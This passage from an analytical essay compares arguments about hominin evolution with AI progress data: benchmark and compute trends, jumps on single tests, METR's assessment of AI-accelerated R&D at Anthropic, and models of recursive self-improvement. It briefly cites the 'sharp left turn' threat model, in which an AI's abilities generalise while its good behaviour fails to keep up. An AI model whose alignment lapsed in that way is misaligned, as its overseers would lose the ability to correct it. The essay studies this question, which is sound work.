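Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, explains the human jump without relying on any change in what selection favoured. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) replies to a prediction, called the "sharp left turn", that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

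He points out that in most species, the members of a generation together take billions of small learning steps, but nearly everything they learned is lost when they die. Only a slight shift in the mix of genes remains. Humans found a way to pass on what they had learned directly, so knowledge began to accumulate.

Suppose each generation learns 1,000 useful things, and natural selection adds the equivalent of one more to the genes. After 100 generations without culture, an animal benefits from 100 things in its genes and 1,000 it learned itself. If culture had preserved everything each generation learned, the animal would have about 100,000. The animals are no better at learning than before, and selection may not have changed.

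Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to fix. Training adjusts a network directly, and developers can keep and copy the result. Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing from the start, whereas the first hominins to become better at learning from others had little to learn. If the human jump came from removing a barrier that AI never had, it is poor evidence that AI will make a similar jump.

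A critic objected on Twitter that evolution had got around the barrier many times, since plenty of animals teach and learn from one another, yet only humans pulled ahead. The critic concluded that there must be a threshold only humans crossed, and said Pope had not explained its cause or size. Pope replied that he disagreed with this description of other species.

The objection identifies a real gap in Pope's explanation. Being able to pass knowledge between generations is not enough if hardly any gets passed on, so Pope needs to explain why humans passed on so much more. One possible reason is that selection changed, in which case his explanation would add to Christiano's instead of competing with it. Another is that copying gradually improved until knowledge could accumulate.

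AI may also face more of a barrier to passing on what it learns than Pope's argument suggests. A language model normally learns nothing lasting from a conversation, so whatever it works out is lost to other copies when the conversation ends. If developers found a reliable way to combine what millions of copies learn in use, AI could go through something like the release he describes. Companies can already train new models on records of how people used the old ones, so the change might come gradually.

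### Unrewarded, or useless until late?

Christiano's case for smooth progress depends on whether cultural ability was easy to evolve but had not been selected for, or was useful only after other abilities had grown. As a test, Ngo asked whether 100,000 years of moderate selection for simple culture, with no increase in brain size or social skill, would be enough to give chimpanzees something useful. He also imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Rohin thought their progress would be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as uneven.

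Selection would have had plenty of time. By the breeder's equation, a selection differential of just 0.01 standard deviations, with a heritability of 0.5, would move a trait by 20 standard deviations in 4,000 generations, if useful variation did not run out. That is more than the entire growth of the hominin brain. Chimpanzees have had about six million years since their line split from ours and have not developed anything like human culture. Chimpanzees that were better at culture must have gained very little from it on balance, or the useful variation must have run out early.

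The children in Herrmann's study are the best evidence that culture may not require exceptional general abilities. They scored no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, yet they could already talk and learn from others. But a child's brain at that age is roughly four-fifths of its adult volume, more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If the tests miss abilities that depend on brain size, the children may have had a large general advantage that their scores didn't reflect.

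The timing is weak evidence the other way. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills probably came after *Homo erectus*, whose brain grew during childhood more like a chimpanzee's and whose groups show few signs of distinct cultures. Brains had already roughly doubled in size by then, as we would expect if culture became valuable only to an animal that was already cleverer. But if cumulative culture began about two million years ago, as Paige's first analysis of stone tools suggested, most of the growth came afterwards.

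Other animals also make it harder to believe that culture was easy to evolve. Many birds and mammals have lived in family groups for millions of years. Teachers in these groups would have been helping relatives, which should have made teaching worthwhile even when they got nothing in return. Yet none of these species developed cumulative culture on anything like the human scale. One lineage might miss an easy improvement because its way of life did not favour it, but it's less likely that all of them did.

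If culture did become valuable only late, selection for it would still have increased at that point, so the pressure on cognition was not constant on either account. The difference between the accounts matters for AI because developers can avoid a jump caused by aiming at the wrong ability, but aiming at the right one does not remove a threshold. Language models don't have to wait for a culture to form around them, but they could still reach a threshold in how well they use what they have read or in how much they can add to it.

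## Has AI progress looked more like a steady climb or a series of jumps?

Overall, AI has improved fairly steadily since 2023, apart from a clear speed-up in 2024 and signs of another in 2026, though scores on individual tests have often jumped. We can't tell from this record whether steady effort produces sudden gains, because developers' effort has grown enormously. But the 2024 speed-up came at about the time developers began training models for something new, so a change of target may have sped up progress in AI as well as in hominins.

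### Effort has not been constant

Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on hominin cognition, but some of the effort behind AI is easy to count. One measure is training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 for the leading models. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

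Yudkowsky considered the possibility that selection on hominin brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, over more than a million years. AI training compute, growing 4.5-fold a year, increases a thousandfold in less than five years.

This growth changes what a straight line on a graph of AI ability means. Suppose an index of ability rises 15 points a year while compute grows 4.5-fold a year:

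| Year | Compute | Compute added that year | Points gained | Points per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 15 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 91 | 71 | 15 | 0.21 |

Each unit of added compute brings less than a quarter as many points as it did the year before, and the line stays straight only because developers keep adding more. If compute had been fixed and ability had still risen 15 points a year, better methods alone would have produced the constant progress. If money or chips ran short, progress that depends on adding compute would probably slow, while progress from better methods alone would not.

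Real progress in AI comes from both larger training runs and better software, which lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI combines its capability scores with data on compute to estimate how much each has contributed.

Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit of measurement. One alternative to an index is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it in 50% of attempts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have recently grown about tenfold a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, horizons grew more slowly than compute at first and faster later. The same systems could therefore show diminishing returns in index points and increasing returns in hours. Palaeoanthropologists have a similar problem with brain size, because it is unclear whether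 to measure growth in millilitres or in doublings.

### The overall trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Epoch AI uses at least four results for each model, from a set of more than three dozen benchmarks. The scores of models that took several of the same tests show which tests are harder, so Epoch can compare two models even if they did not take exactly the same ones.

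Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The figures for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Time horizons followed a similar pattern, with a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

Epoch AI later estimated the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the record score rose unevenly. It went from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, a gain that would have taken about 19 months at the old pace. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace. Steps that small are hard to distinguish from error, because the 90 percent range for a single model is often about six points wide.

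Something like a jump occurred in late 2024, although it was small compared with the difference between chimpanzee and human technology. Progress then continued steadily at a faster rate than before.

### Why single tests jump

Progress on individual benchmarks looks much less steady. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar environments in which a player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 percent in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

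The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a similar change in mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, and its successor Fable 5 scored 88 percent within months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 percent, so part of this jump was Anthropic catching up.

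Even steady improvement can produce such jumps. In a simplified version of the method behind indexes of this kind, a model's score depends on how far its ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.8 × (ability − difficulty)))**

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and it sets how sharply scores rise. If ability increases by 15 points a year, the scores are as follows:

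| Months | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 1% |
| 2.4 | −3 | 8% |
| 4.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 7.2 | +3 | 92% |
| 9.6 | +6 | 99% |

In this example, a score rises from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months, although ability never starts improving faster. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 alone is therefore weak evidence of a leap in ability, though the example doesn't prove that steady improvement caused it. Steady improvement could also have taken early hominins from almost never managing a technique to managing it routinely.

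Combining tests also hides real jumps. If a model gains 60 percentage points on one test out of 40 and nothing on the rest, its average rises by only 1.5 points. The index is more complicated than an average, but it also tends to smooth out a change in one skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point difference between the two skills represents about five months of progress at the recent pace.

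A sudden improvement in everything at once would still show up in the index, because no lagging skills would offset it. The index is therefore better evidence against a general jump than against jumps in particular abilities.

The index also has no natural unit. According to Globaia, which plots Epoch's data, the scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier scale, Epoch described progress as 0.6 units a year. Converting between the two scales, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, keeps a straight line straight. But if the practical value of a model doubled with every five points, its value would rise eightfold a year while the index still rose in a straight line. Epoch AI makes a similar choice of scale when it takes the logarithm of time horizons, which turns rapid growth in hours into a nearly straight line.

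### A change in what developers reward

Christiano argued that humans pulled ahead when selection began to favour new abilities, and that AI would progress smoothly because developers would aim for usefulness throughout. The speed-up in 2024 supports his claim about humans better than his prediction about AI.

Early language models learned mainly to predict text. Companies then trained them further to give answers people liked. For reasoning models, developers greatly expanded a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. Developers had always wanted models to solve hard problems, but now they rewarded this ability much more directly.

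Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and the greater use of reinforcement learning. Its data make a connection more likely, because the best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, close to the earlier pace, while the top score among all models rose by 14. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these methods, since companies were also moving their best people and most of their attention to reasoning models.

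The amount of effort changed too, so the new target can't be the whole explanation. As with selection on cognition, a method's share of the total matters as well as the total. If reinforcement learning's share of compute rises from 1 to 50 percent over two years while total compute grows 4.5-fold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows about a thousandfold (50 × 20). After that, its share can at most double, so its growth must slow towards that of total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

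If that is right, the 2024 speed-up was partly a one-off gain from moving effort to a neglected method. A hominin population might have made a similar gain when its way of life began to reward learning. But changing the target only roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, whereas Christiano's explanation requires a much larger effect, with a change in selection accounting for most of the human lead over apes.

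Abilities that developers didn't aim for can also improve suddenly. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In a statement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model improved even on robotics tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. This is the kind of by-product Ngo worried about. But the evidence comes from the company selling the model, and training in related skills such as vision and programming may have helped.

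### Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can get better at their work as AI improves, because they use it to build more AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a substantial speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. A private version was worded with less certainty and called a doubling plausible.

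METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

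These estimates are less certain than the headline makes them seem. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further doubts: that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

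Outsiders can't easily check the result either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

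Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50). The remaining 45 percent could easily include waiting for experiments to finish.

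Public data show a weaker acceleration. Anthropic's best released model improved by about 13 points a year on Epoch's scores between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 18 over the following year. The best score from any company rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026, which is almost exactly the pace since 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says someone looking only at public models could argue that progress stepped up once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise didn't change pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

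The dispute also affects Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also said the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic maintained in November that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

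### How strong is the feedback?

A doubling of pace could be a step towards explosive growth or a gain that soon levels off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, models the difference through the strength of feedback from better AI to faster AI research. In a very simple version, an initial improvement of 10 percent leads to a further improvement *k* times as large, which leads to another, and so on:

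**total improvement = 10% ÷ (1 − *k*)**

If *k* is 0.5, the total is 20 percent, and if *k* is 0.9, the total is 100 percent. If *k* is 1 or more, the improvements never die away unless something else limits them. Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy relies on the same sum.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stall an acceleration, as could abilities that turn out to be useful only for AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

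Investment can add to the feedback. In the economic model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these effects can overcome the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. Rising investment may therefore be partly an effect of better AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that how long each round of improvement takes also matters. If every round doubles ability and takes six months, growth is exponential. Ability could grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds kept getting shorter, say six months, then three, then one and a half, which would fit infinitely many rounds into one year. Real training runs and experiments take time, so the length of a round can't keep halving forever, although growth could still be extremely fast before the rounds reached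 their minimum length.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano would have expected

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano predicted how an index invented in 2025 would behave, so the comparison below is a reconstruction from their arguments.

| Observation | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability rises steadily | Expects it | Allows it until AI passes a threshold |
| Scores on single tests jump | Allows it, especially in neglected areas | Expects it |
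| A new training target speeds up progress | Allows it, though he thought the field's overall target was stable | Allows it |
| Several companies stay close together | Expects it | Allows it until one makes a breakthrough |
| AI roughly doubles the pace at one company | Expects modest help before explosive help | Allows it as an early stage of something faster |

The record fits Christiano's expectations slightly better, but mainly because he made more definite claims about the period before AI becomes extremely powerful. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction is about what happens after that point, so several more years on the same trend would not refute him. Christiano would find it very hard to explain a jump of 30 index points in one month without a matching jump in effort.

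Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one question on which they gave different probabilities. In 2022 Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. If we take Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16, the result doubles the odds in favour of his view, so someone who started out undecided between the two would move to 67 percent for Yudkowsky's. This is real evidence for his view, but it concerns one skill, in a field where correct answers are unusually easy to reward.

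Christiano's prediction was about usefulness, which test scores measure imperfectly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

Usefulness could still rise abruptly. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole job only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the job 90 percent of the time. A person who checks each step can make the weaker model useful much sooner, so usefulness would rise more gradually when people and AI share the work than when an AI has to do it alone.
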